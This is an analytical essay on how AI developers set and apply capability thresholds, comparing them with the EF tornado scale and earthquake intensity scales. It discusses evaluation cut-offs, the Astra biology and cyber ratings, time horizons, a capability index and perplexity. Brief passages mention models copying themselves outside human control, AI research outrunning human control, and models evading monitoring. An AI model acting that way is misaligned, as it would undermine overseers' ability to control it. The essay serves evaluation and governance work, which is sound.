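A capability threshold is a level of model ability, while a risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled, because people ultimately care about harm, but much harder to apply reliably.

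Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The expected number of successes rises from 0.01 a year to 0.05, which a regulator could compare with an agreed limit. But someone has to estimate the number of groups and both probabilities, and tests of the model can at best help with only one of these, the chance of success with the model.

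Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. That seems right for now. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants tiers that reflect a model's users and surroundings, but this would bring some of those uncertain numbers back into the rating.

Companies already state how severe a harm must be to count toward a risk threshold, though the level varies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its framework for regulators includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A full risk threshold would also include the probability of such harm.

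Compute thresholds count the arithmetic that goes into training a model, and they are the easiest to apply. A standard approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model and D is the number of word fragments (tokens) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

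That is just over 10²⁵, the point above which the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and an outsider can check it without testing the model. But compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning were producing new capabilities with less training than before. Compute is more useful for deciding which companies have to run the tests than for interpreting the results.

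### From tests to a decision

Companies usually start with automated tests, because they can rerun them on every new model. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It then looks for confirmation from outside evaluators and from expert red-teamers, who probe the model for dangerous abilities.

Some developers also run uplift trials. They give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. Of all the evidence, these trials most closely match the wording of the biological thresholds, because the second group shows what people can do without the model. But they are slow and expensive, and tests that depend on people are hard to fit between frequent releases. OpenAI plans to rely on tests that scale, with "periodic deeper dives" to check them.

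In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its novel-weapons threshold. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and noted that the decision depended heavily on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May and involved designing RNA sequences.

AI developers have used surveys to set cut-offs on tests and to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI has asked outside specialists where to put the cut-offs on some of its tests. Anthropic has asked its own technical staff whether a model could replace people who do similar work. Staff are well placed to answer because the research threshold is about their own jobs. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers.

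Companies choose a tier from this evidence by judgement rather than by formula. OpenAI describes this last step as a holistic judgement on the "totality of available evidence". Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with the risks from other companies' models. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted report.

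The people who make the final decision about an AI model run the company that wants to release it, whereas a tornado surveyor works for a public agency that gains nothing from a low rating.

Anthropic originally tried to tie decisions more closely to particular tests. In October 2024 it stopped specifying them in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a requirement for a 6× buffer below each threshold, saying the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. In 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a reason to doubt that AI ability can be rated on a single EF-style scale, especially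 since Anthropic had tried to build one.

Anthropic has also loosened its commitments for when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready for the next level. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

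### When nobody can rule a threshold out

Many of the abilities that thresholds describe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, can't be tested directly. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each "tripwire" capability, one that would call for strong safeguards, with the hardest relevant tests that anyone could feasibly run. If a model fails even those tests, its developer has good reason to think it lacks the tripwire capability. If it passes, the developer has no harder test to run and should treat the tripwire as crossed unless there is another strong reason not to. Developers can save money by running cheaper tests first, as long as a model that fails a cheap test would also fail the hard one.

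The scheme depends on failure being good evidence of inability, but a model may fail a test for other reasons. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or more attempts may later improve it. A failed test therefore limits the estimate of a model's ability much less firmly than an ordinary house left standing after a tornado limits the estimate of wind speed at that spot, where the upper limit is fairly firm.

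In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having concluded that the model had crossed the next capability threshold. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from that threshold, and Anthropic could not show this for biological weapons.

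OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. The surveyors at Enderlin did the reverse, keeping the tornado at EF3 until they had evidence for a higher rating. A cautious AI developer assigns the highest tier it cannot exclude. This precautionary rule is better for choosing safeguards, but it makes records ambiguous, because a High rating may mean that a model has the ability or only that the tests were too weak to tell.

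### How Astra came to be rated High for biology

Astra's biological rating is a recent example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level, all about solving problems in the laboratory. OpenAI believes practical know-how is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. In the virology test, for example, the model reads a description of an experiment and must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, with no credit for a partly correct answer.

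| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Three of the cut-offs are estimates of the 80th percentile among experts, the score that only a fifth of them beat. OpenAI based these estimates on groups of 36 virologists, 19 scientists and 12 scientists. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on how well the best two or three happened to do. For the tacit knowledge test, the cut-off is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

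All these cut-offs are based on expert performance, but the High threshold is about novices, so OpenAI has to assume that a model that troubleshoots like a good virologist would be a real help to a novice. That is plausible, but the novice also has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and carry out the advice. An uplift trial would test those steps, which a written exam can't do.

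The adjustment for refusals also matters. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, which can make a raw score understate a model's capability, so it counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper estimate. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60, and the adjustment adds another 16. Without the adjustment, Astra would have passed only two of the four tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores instead. By that method, Astra would get about 38 out of 44 on the tacit knowledge test, or 86%, which is still above the cut-off. The result therefore looks fairly solid, though the margin depends on how refusals are scored.

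Three of the four results were above the cut-offs, so OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High. It added that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that further laboratory trials might change the conclusion. In a summary elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI says that Astra "reaches" the High level but does not mention that the rating was a precaution.

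OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra was Critical for biology, meaning that it could help an expert create a new kind of threat or complete the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts the results of real experiments. In one, Astra predicted how well variants of a harmless virus shell would package DNA. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the measured results, below the cut-off of 0.600. Astra also fell short on the other three tests, which involved protein function, bat coronaviruses and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI therefore kept Astra's rating at High.

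These cut-offs are much less firm than the ones for High. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says three were difficult to set. For those three it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case also on a statistical baseline. This is a kind of expert elicitation, like the one behind the EF scale. But the Texas Tech team published each expert's estimate, while OpenAI reported only the resulting cut-offs, so readers can't see how much the 14 experts disagreed. If the cut-off for the virus shells had been 0.500, Astra would have passed, and so would its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

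### Deciding that Astra was Critical for cyber

For cybersecurity, OpenAI published scores but no cut-offs, so the move from "cannot rule out" in August to "meets" in September rested even more on judgement. The strongest evidence was the attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents, or helper processes, at once. They could supervise it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

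Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

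OpenAI decided that this evidence was enough for a Critical rating. Choosing the higher rating was probably right, given the harm that wrongly ruling out Critical could cause, but another rater with the same evidence could have chosen High.

Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating was supposed to make OpenAI halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. In practice, OpenAI paused only part of the work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place and four days before it announced that Astra met the threshold. It also plans to revise the framework, so it was still working out what a Critical rating should require when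 the first model reached it.

### The parts compared with the EF scale

Astra's biological rating can be set beside the roofless house from the EF scale, part by part.

| Part | EF scale | Astra's biological rating |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying quantity | Wind speed near the ground | How much the model could help a novice make a known weapon |
| Indicator | A family house | A virology troubleshooting test |
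| Degree | Roof gone, most walls standing | 55.78% of questions correct |
| Bounds | 104 to 142 mph, expected 122 | None for the amount of help |
| Rater | A National Weather Service surveyor | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Category | EF2 | High |

The EF scale lists ten degrees of damage for a house, each with its own wind speed and bounds on that speed. OpenAI can put a margin of error on a test score, but it has no estimate, and therefore no bounds, for how much help a model that scores 55.78% would provide. It learns from each test only whether the model is above or below a cut-off.

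This also makes it hard to combine indicators. A surveyor who finds a roofless house and a snapped hardwood tree can estimate a wind speed from each, then check how far apart the estimates are and whether their ranges overlap. OpenAI had results above the cut-off on three biology tests and below it on a fourth, but no common unit for comparing them.

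## Is there an underlying quantity to measure in AI?

Tornado surveyors can use wind speed as a common unit for damage to a house and the tree beside it, because both stood in the same wind. OpenAI lacked a common unit for Astra's biology scores.

It isn't obvious that AI has a single underlying quantity to measure, as tornadoes have wind speed. If a damaged house and a damaged tree give different estimates of the same wind speed, at least one estimate is probably off. But if a model does well on a virology test and badly at hacking, both results can be right, because the model may be better at biology. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for wind speed, including the length of task a model can complete, an index that combines many test scores, and how accurately a model predicts text.

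### The case against equal steps

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has a measure of AI capability on which equal steps mean equal improvements. He splits the inference from a test score to capability into two stages. The first goes from the score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions, and the second goes from that to what people care about, such as being good at maths.

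Both stages can be imprecise if you only want a ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But both stages must be almost exact to tell you how much better, and nobody would conclude from these scores that the first person is 50% better at maths.

The second stage can make the same ten-point rise in a score a huge improvement or a trivial one. With an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability. A system that looks for scientific breakthroughs could transform a field even with a low success rate, and raising that rate further would matter less.

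Lewis accepts that some contests have a proper unit. In the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, each player has a strength, and the odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. Doubling your strength doubles your odds against everyone. This works for chess because being good at chess nearly means winning at it. Even in chess, the unit fails at the top, since the best engines never lose to people and few would call them infinitely better. Most dangerous abilities are less like contests than chess is. If one AI model beats another on 999 of 1,000 coding problems, its Bradley-Terry strength is 999 times the other's, but it isn't a thousand times better at writing software.

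The replies on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly accepted this. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. Another objected that temperature, the standard example of a good scale, was never simple either, because two kinds of thermometer can each seem linear yet agree only at the two points where they were calibrated to match. The second commenter also thought general capability was too broad to measure and suggested narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to enable a bioterrorist to produce a new virus.

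Lewis also points out that mercury and alcohol expand a little differently, and that physicists reached a real temperature scale by improving their theories and instruments in turn. He thinks AI measurement could follow the same path but has very few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, which seems to be the main problem. His argument still allows AI systems to be ranked, and he even accepts that people can roughly rank the gaps between things. For example, most people would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. But he rules out reading the exact sizes of gaps off the existing graphs.

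### Time horizons

The measure that looks most like a physical quantity is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. (For two people, that is the square root of one time multiplied by the other.) Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each model:

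P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. If α were 1 and the logarithms were natural, the formula would reduce to h/(h + t). The model would then complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

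GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. For years horizons grew about threefold a year, and *METR time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, puts the more recent rate at about tenfold a year. The individual estimates are rough: METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. According to Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, METR could not reliably measure the later Claude Mythos Preview.

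Minutes have equal steps and a true zero, but equal increases in minutes aren't necessarily equal increases in ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was 426 minutes longer. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that increase would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis reasonably considers this absurd.

Counting doublings gives a more believable picture. Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, which is 13 doublings above GPT-2. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also uses the logarithm of the horizon, because it rises in roughly a straight line. But a straight line over time doesn't prove that each doubling is an equal gain in capability unless we already know that AI improves at a steady rate.

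Lewis has a better reason for using logarithms. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and their ability. A doctoral student in maths might solve in an hour what would take a layperson weeks of study, yet few would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. A task's length therefore depends on who is timed. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's codebase. If METR had timed people that fast on every task, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 72 minutes. All the other horizons would shrink by the same factor, so the number of doublings between models would stay the same.

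The logarithmic version of the time horizon could count as an interval scale if longer tasks differed from shorter ones only in length. But *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the short tasks tend to be easy, like a web search, while the long ones often need specialist knowledge of machine learning, so the horizon measures expertise as well as the ability to sustain long work.

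The fitted curve can also put models in the wrong order. If Opus 4.6's results were edited so that it passed all the short tasks it failed, its record would be strictly better, but its horizon would fall by about 25%. The extra successes would make the curve steeper, so it would cross 50% at a shorter task length. This matters more for tiers than the argument about doublings does, because tiers depend on order.

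The tasks cover software, machine learning and some cybersecurity, so the horizon measures fairly general technical ability. METR uses it as one input when judging particular dangers. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR combined an on-trend horizon with other evidence and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement with respect to two threats: automated AI research, and models that copy themselves and operate outside human control. Inferring anything about virology from the horizon would be much harder.

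### Putting models and tests on one scale

Item response models come from educational testing. They estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. The best-known one for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Its formula resembles METR's:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

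C_m is the ability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b is larger for a benchmark whose scores rise over a narrower range of ability.

Take two invented tests. The easier one has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and the harder one has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. Three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 would get these scores:

| Model | Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
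|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| C | 3 | 95% | 88% |

In practice Epoch has only the scores, and it estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Once it has the difficulty and slope of each test, it can estimate the ability of a model that took only one of them. If model C had taken only the harder test, its score of 88% would still imply an ability of 3 and a predicted score of 95% on the easier test. This improves on a list of separate percentages because it supplies the kind of common unit that OpenAI's biology results lacked.

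The index's unit and zero are arbitrary. You can add 100 to every ability and difficulty without changing any predicted score. Epoch AI once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150 because it changed the scale. This is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so if the formula is right, the index is an interval scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158.

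But the equal steps come from the curve σ. On the easier test, model B beats A by 15 points and C beats B by 7. The logistic curve treats these as equal gains in ability, while a straight line would make the first about twice as large as the second. A straight line could not fit both tests in this example, because both gains are 38 points on the harder one. Real results are less clear-cut. Lewis cites a comparison by the index's developers in which a logistic curve and a clipped straight line fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

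The harder test can answer the question only if both tests have the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. If each test can have its own curve, you can stretch the ability scale however you like, adjust the curves to compensate and fit the scores just as well, so the scores determine only the order of the models. Lewis doubts that dozens of unrelated benchmarks share one curve, and nobody designed them to. Selecting tests that do would help, but the resulting unit would measure success on those test questions, and you would still need the second stage of his inference.

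The mix of benchmarks has also changed. Epoch found that the top score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and found a similar but smaller acceleration in METR's horizons. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones, and many of them test the step-by-step reasoning that new models were then learning to do. He suspects that this change in the tests caused part of the acceleration, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. Both measures might have this fault, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

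The index tracks general ability. Anthropic adopted a version of it for its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. *Over eight months of progress in two* used those scores to argue that Anthropic had made more than half a year of normal progress in two months. Ranking Mythos Preview above its predecessors only requires the index to put models in the right order, but the claim about months also requires a one-point gain to represent the same increase in ability at the top of the index as it does lower down.

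One reply to Lewis was that the ECI and the time horizon measure the same thing in different units. He largely agrees, since one is close to the logarithm of the other. But equal steps on the ECI and equal steps in minutes can't both be equal improvements, and agreement between the two measures doesn't show which steps are.

### Grading what a task demands

One can describe difficulty instead of inferring it from scores. The OECD has published trial five-level scales for nine domains, including language, problem solving and social interaction. On the language scale, level 1 is keyword search in one language, and level 3 includes essay scoring. Level 5 requires humour, critical thinking and the ability to learn any language from a small amount of data.

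These levels are ordinal, as nothing suggests that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5. Each level also describes several abilities, on the assumption that they rise together. The language scale combines six, including knowledge, reasoning and learning. The OECD's own ratings, from the time of GPT-4o, show that this assumption can fail. In problem solving, the OECD found that language models could take problems in everyday words (level 3), but the kinds of problem they could handle were nearer level 1, so a single level cannot describe both results.

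ADeLe (annotated demand levels) applies the idea to individual test questions by rating each one on several scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. Researchers can then see at what level a model starts to fail on each scale, which gives a profile of the model instead of a single number.

Neither scheme has a scale for making weapons or breaking into computers. Demand scales could still be useful for dangerous abilities, because they offer an explanation that scores alone don't. An engineer can explain why the roof of a house fails before the walls. Similarly, someone who has graded two hacking challenges by the planning and knowledge they require can explain why success at one should imply success at the other, and then check whether it does.

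### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no exam at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare models by how well they predict text and use the results to set shared safety standards. A language model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If q_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

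log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln q_i

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. The measurement applies to the base model, before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant.

OpenAI tested its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156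 a year after that. At the faster rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months.

Perplexity has the best claim of any candidate to being a real unit. Anyone with the model and the text can compute it without using raters or choosing a curve. But nobody has a theory of what a model at 0.70 will be able to do, whereas engineers know what load a 120 mph wind puts on a roof. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objecting that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph.

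*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) showed mathematically that lower perplexity does not guarantee fewer mistakes. One model could answer every question in a two-choice test correctly while giving the right answer only 60% probability each time. Its perplexity would be 1/0.6, or 1.67. A second model could give the right answer 99% probability on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the rest. It would get a tenth of the questions wrong, but its perplexity would be better, at 1.11.

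Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss (another name for log-perplexity). Yet the two models scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

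凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the rest of Kaplan's case. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also easily evade a limit by changing their training in ways that worsened the loss without making the model worse. A limit would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research.

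Some data support the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

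Mowshowitz observes that on OpenAI's own graph, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If perplexity were the underlying quantity, capability would have barely changed over that time too. He also warns that companies divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare, but he still wants every company to publish them. That seems sensible, because a sudden fall in one company's perplexity is good evidence that its next models will be stronger, even if it doesn't show whether they will be better at biology or at hacking.

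### Speeding up research

Another approach is to define a level by what a model accomplishes. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* focuses on how much a model speeds up the work of AI researchers. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having employees who work three times as fast but have only the AI tools of January 2023. The next levels are 10x AIs, then AIs that beat top human experts at virtually all intellectual work that can be done remotely, and then AIs far beyond any human.

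Faster employees don't speed up the whole field by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. The post assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from software and the rest from more computing. If a shortage of computing wastes a quarter of the extra labour, a threefold speed-up of labour counts as 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5. Overall progress then runs at

3/5 + 2/5 × 2.5 = 1.6 times its normal speed.

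On the same assumptions, doubling progress, as in Anthropic's research threshold, would require labour to run about 4.3 times faster. The post argues for defining levels by labour because people disagree about how much computing power limits research, a question that has little to do with the model's ability.

This scale has a true zero and proper multiples as a measure of labour, but it is only ordinal as a measure of the model. The top two levels aren't multiples of anything, and a rise from 3x to 10x might take a small or large improvement in the model. Unlike the other candidates, though, the scale measures something close to a danger, since the worry is that AI will improve AI faster than people can keep control of it.

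The definition is harder to apply than it looks. A commenter pointed out that companies now use AI models to generate and grade training data on a scale that no number of faster employees could match, so even an old model might count as a large speed-up. The post's author replied that the definition should cover only work employees would typically do. The commenter answered that an AI could then score below 2x and still cause very rapid progress by mass-producing training environments.

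Measurements are scarce too. Lewis notes that while time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats on the second figure. Either performance on long test tasks is a poor guide to useful work, or people take time to learn how to use a new tool. The post allows for the second possibility by giving a company about six months to adapt before anyone measures the speed-up, which is a long delay for a regulator who has to decide before release.

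### One number for several dangers

There is some basis for rating AI capability with a single number. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. A company can therefore use a general index as a low-effort check on when to test further. If a new model scores well above the last one, the company should rerun its full set of dangerous-capability tests.

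It is a poor substitute for those tests. For example, Astra solved far more of Irregular's hacking challenges than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did no better at predicting how well virus shells would package DNA. Some of this contrast may arise because one test is more sensitive than the other. But anyone who had inferred Astra's biology ability from its general improvement would have expected a higher score on the virus-shell test than it got.

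Combining the dangers would also require weights. If one model is better at hacking and another at virology, their order depends on the weight given to each subject, and no measurement can determine those weights. Developers avoid the problem by setting a separate threshold for each danger.

The same problem arises within each danger, as with attacks on browsers and on power stations. There is no natural place to stop dividing, but a practical rule is that two abilities can share a scale if they would call for the same safeguards at about the same time.

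### Do tiers need equal steps?

Much of Lewis's argument may not matter for tiers. He is mainly concerned with claims about the pace of progress, whereas a tier depends only on which side of a threshold a model falls. If the threshold is a score of 60, cubing every score moves it to 216,000 but leaves the same models above it. A scale can also rank two weak models in the wrong order and still be good enough, as long as it correctly separates models close to the threshold.

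That is enough for deciding when safeguards apply, but it doesn't allow everything that tornado raters do with miles per hour. For example, the Texas Tech team averaged six experts' estimates, but an average of ordinal ratings depends on how the tiers are numbered. If three raters put one model in tiers 1, 1 and 4, and all put another in tier 2, both models average 2. If the top tier were numbered 10 instead of 4, the same ratings would average 4 and 2.

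Correcting a rating and setting a safety margin also require a unit. A surveyor who finds that a building was weakly nailed can lower the wind speed estimate by some miles per hour. If an AI model breaks into a poorly defended hospital network, a rater knows that this should count for less than breaking into a bank, but can't subtract anything from "High". Anthropic's old safety buffer of 6× below each threshold made sense only with a quantity that could be multiplied by six.

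Raters can work around some of this by taking medians, which don't depend on how the tiers are numbered. In the example, the median tiers are 1 and 2 under either numbering. Raters can also compare a model with others that attacked the same target, and test more often instead of predicting when a model will reach the next threshold. An ordinal scale for each danger is probably enough for deciding which safeguards to apply, as long as someone has checked the order near the threshold. Correcting for weak targets is still the hardest thing to do without a unit.

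For some dangers, a unit is available if evaluators don't try to measure ability in the abstract. An uplift trial, such as the simulated bioweapons exercise that the Frontier Model Forum describes, measures the difference in success rates between novices with and without the model. The unit has equal steps in a quantity people care about, because for a fixed number of attempts, each extra percentage point adds the same number of expected successes, whether the rate rises from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%. But the difference depends on the novices and the task as well as the model.

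## Strength at the source and damage at the site: earthquakes and AI incidents

Earthquake damage, like the result of an uplift trial, depends on several things. Whether a wall cracks depends on the earthquake's size and distance, the ground under the house and the builder's skill. Seismologists therefore use one number for the earthquake and a separate number for each place it shook. They can also estimate the earthquake's size from the shaking in many places.

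If the same approach worked for AI, raters could estimate what a model can do from the harm people have done with it. This would depend on the third premise of the argument for AI tiers, that raters can correct for differences in vulnerability. Earthquakes probably offer the strongest support for this premise, because seismologists have built the correction into the scale.

### One magnitude, many intensities

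Magnitude is the size of an earthquake at its source. According to the United States Geological Survey (USGS) page *What is the difference between earthquake magnitude and earthquake intensity?*, an earthquake has only one magnitude, which doesn't depend on where anyone measures it. Each whole step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy released.

Intensity is the strength of the shaking at one place, and it generally falls with distance from the source. In *European Macroseismic Scale 1998*, Grünthal (1998) accepts "the intensity at Pienza was 5" but calls it improper to give an earthquake's intensity without naming a place.

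American seismologists use the Modified Mercalli scale, which has twelve grades. At grade II only a few people at rest notice the shaking, mostly on upper floors. At VI everyone feels it and some heavy furniture moves. At VIII damage is slight in specially designed buildings, considerable in ordinary solid buildings, which may partly collapse, and great in poorly built ones. At XII the damage is total. Structural engineers usually help assign grades VIII and above, according to USGS's *Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale*, because those grades depend on building damage rather than on what people felt.

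Grade VIII roughly accounts for vulnerability by listing different outcomes for buildings of different quality. An EF surveyor has to account for it house by house, by examining nails and anchor bolts.

### How the European scale corrects for weak buildings

The European Macroseismic Scale of 1998 (EMS-98) also has twelve degrees, but it treats vulnerability much more systematically. The surveyor first puts each building into one of six classes. Adobe houses are typically class A, brick buildings B and reinforced concrete buildings C. Classes D to F cover progressively stronger buildings, most of them designed to resist earthquakes.

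The surveyor then grades the damage from 1 to 5. In a brick or stone building, grade 1 means hairline cracks in very few walls. At grade 3 most walls have large cracks and roof tiles come off, and at grade 5 the building has completely or almost completely collapsed.

Finally, the surveyor works out whether "few", "many" or "most" buildings of each class reached each grade. The manual defines these words with a diagram of slightly overlapping ranges, so that nobody treats the boundaries as exact. *European Macroseismic Scale 1998 (EMS-98)*, from Catalonia's cartographic and geological institute (ICGC), gives approximate figures of 1 to 15% for "few", 15 to 55% for "many" and more than 55% for "most".

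This table gives the damage grade that many buildings of each class reach at four degrees of intensity.

| Intensity | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | – |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 (most) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If many class B buildings have grade 3 damage, the intensity is 8. The same damage to class C buildings means an intensity of 9, since it takes stronger shaking to damage a stronger building. A difference of one class therefore changes the estimate by one degree.

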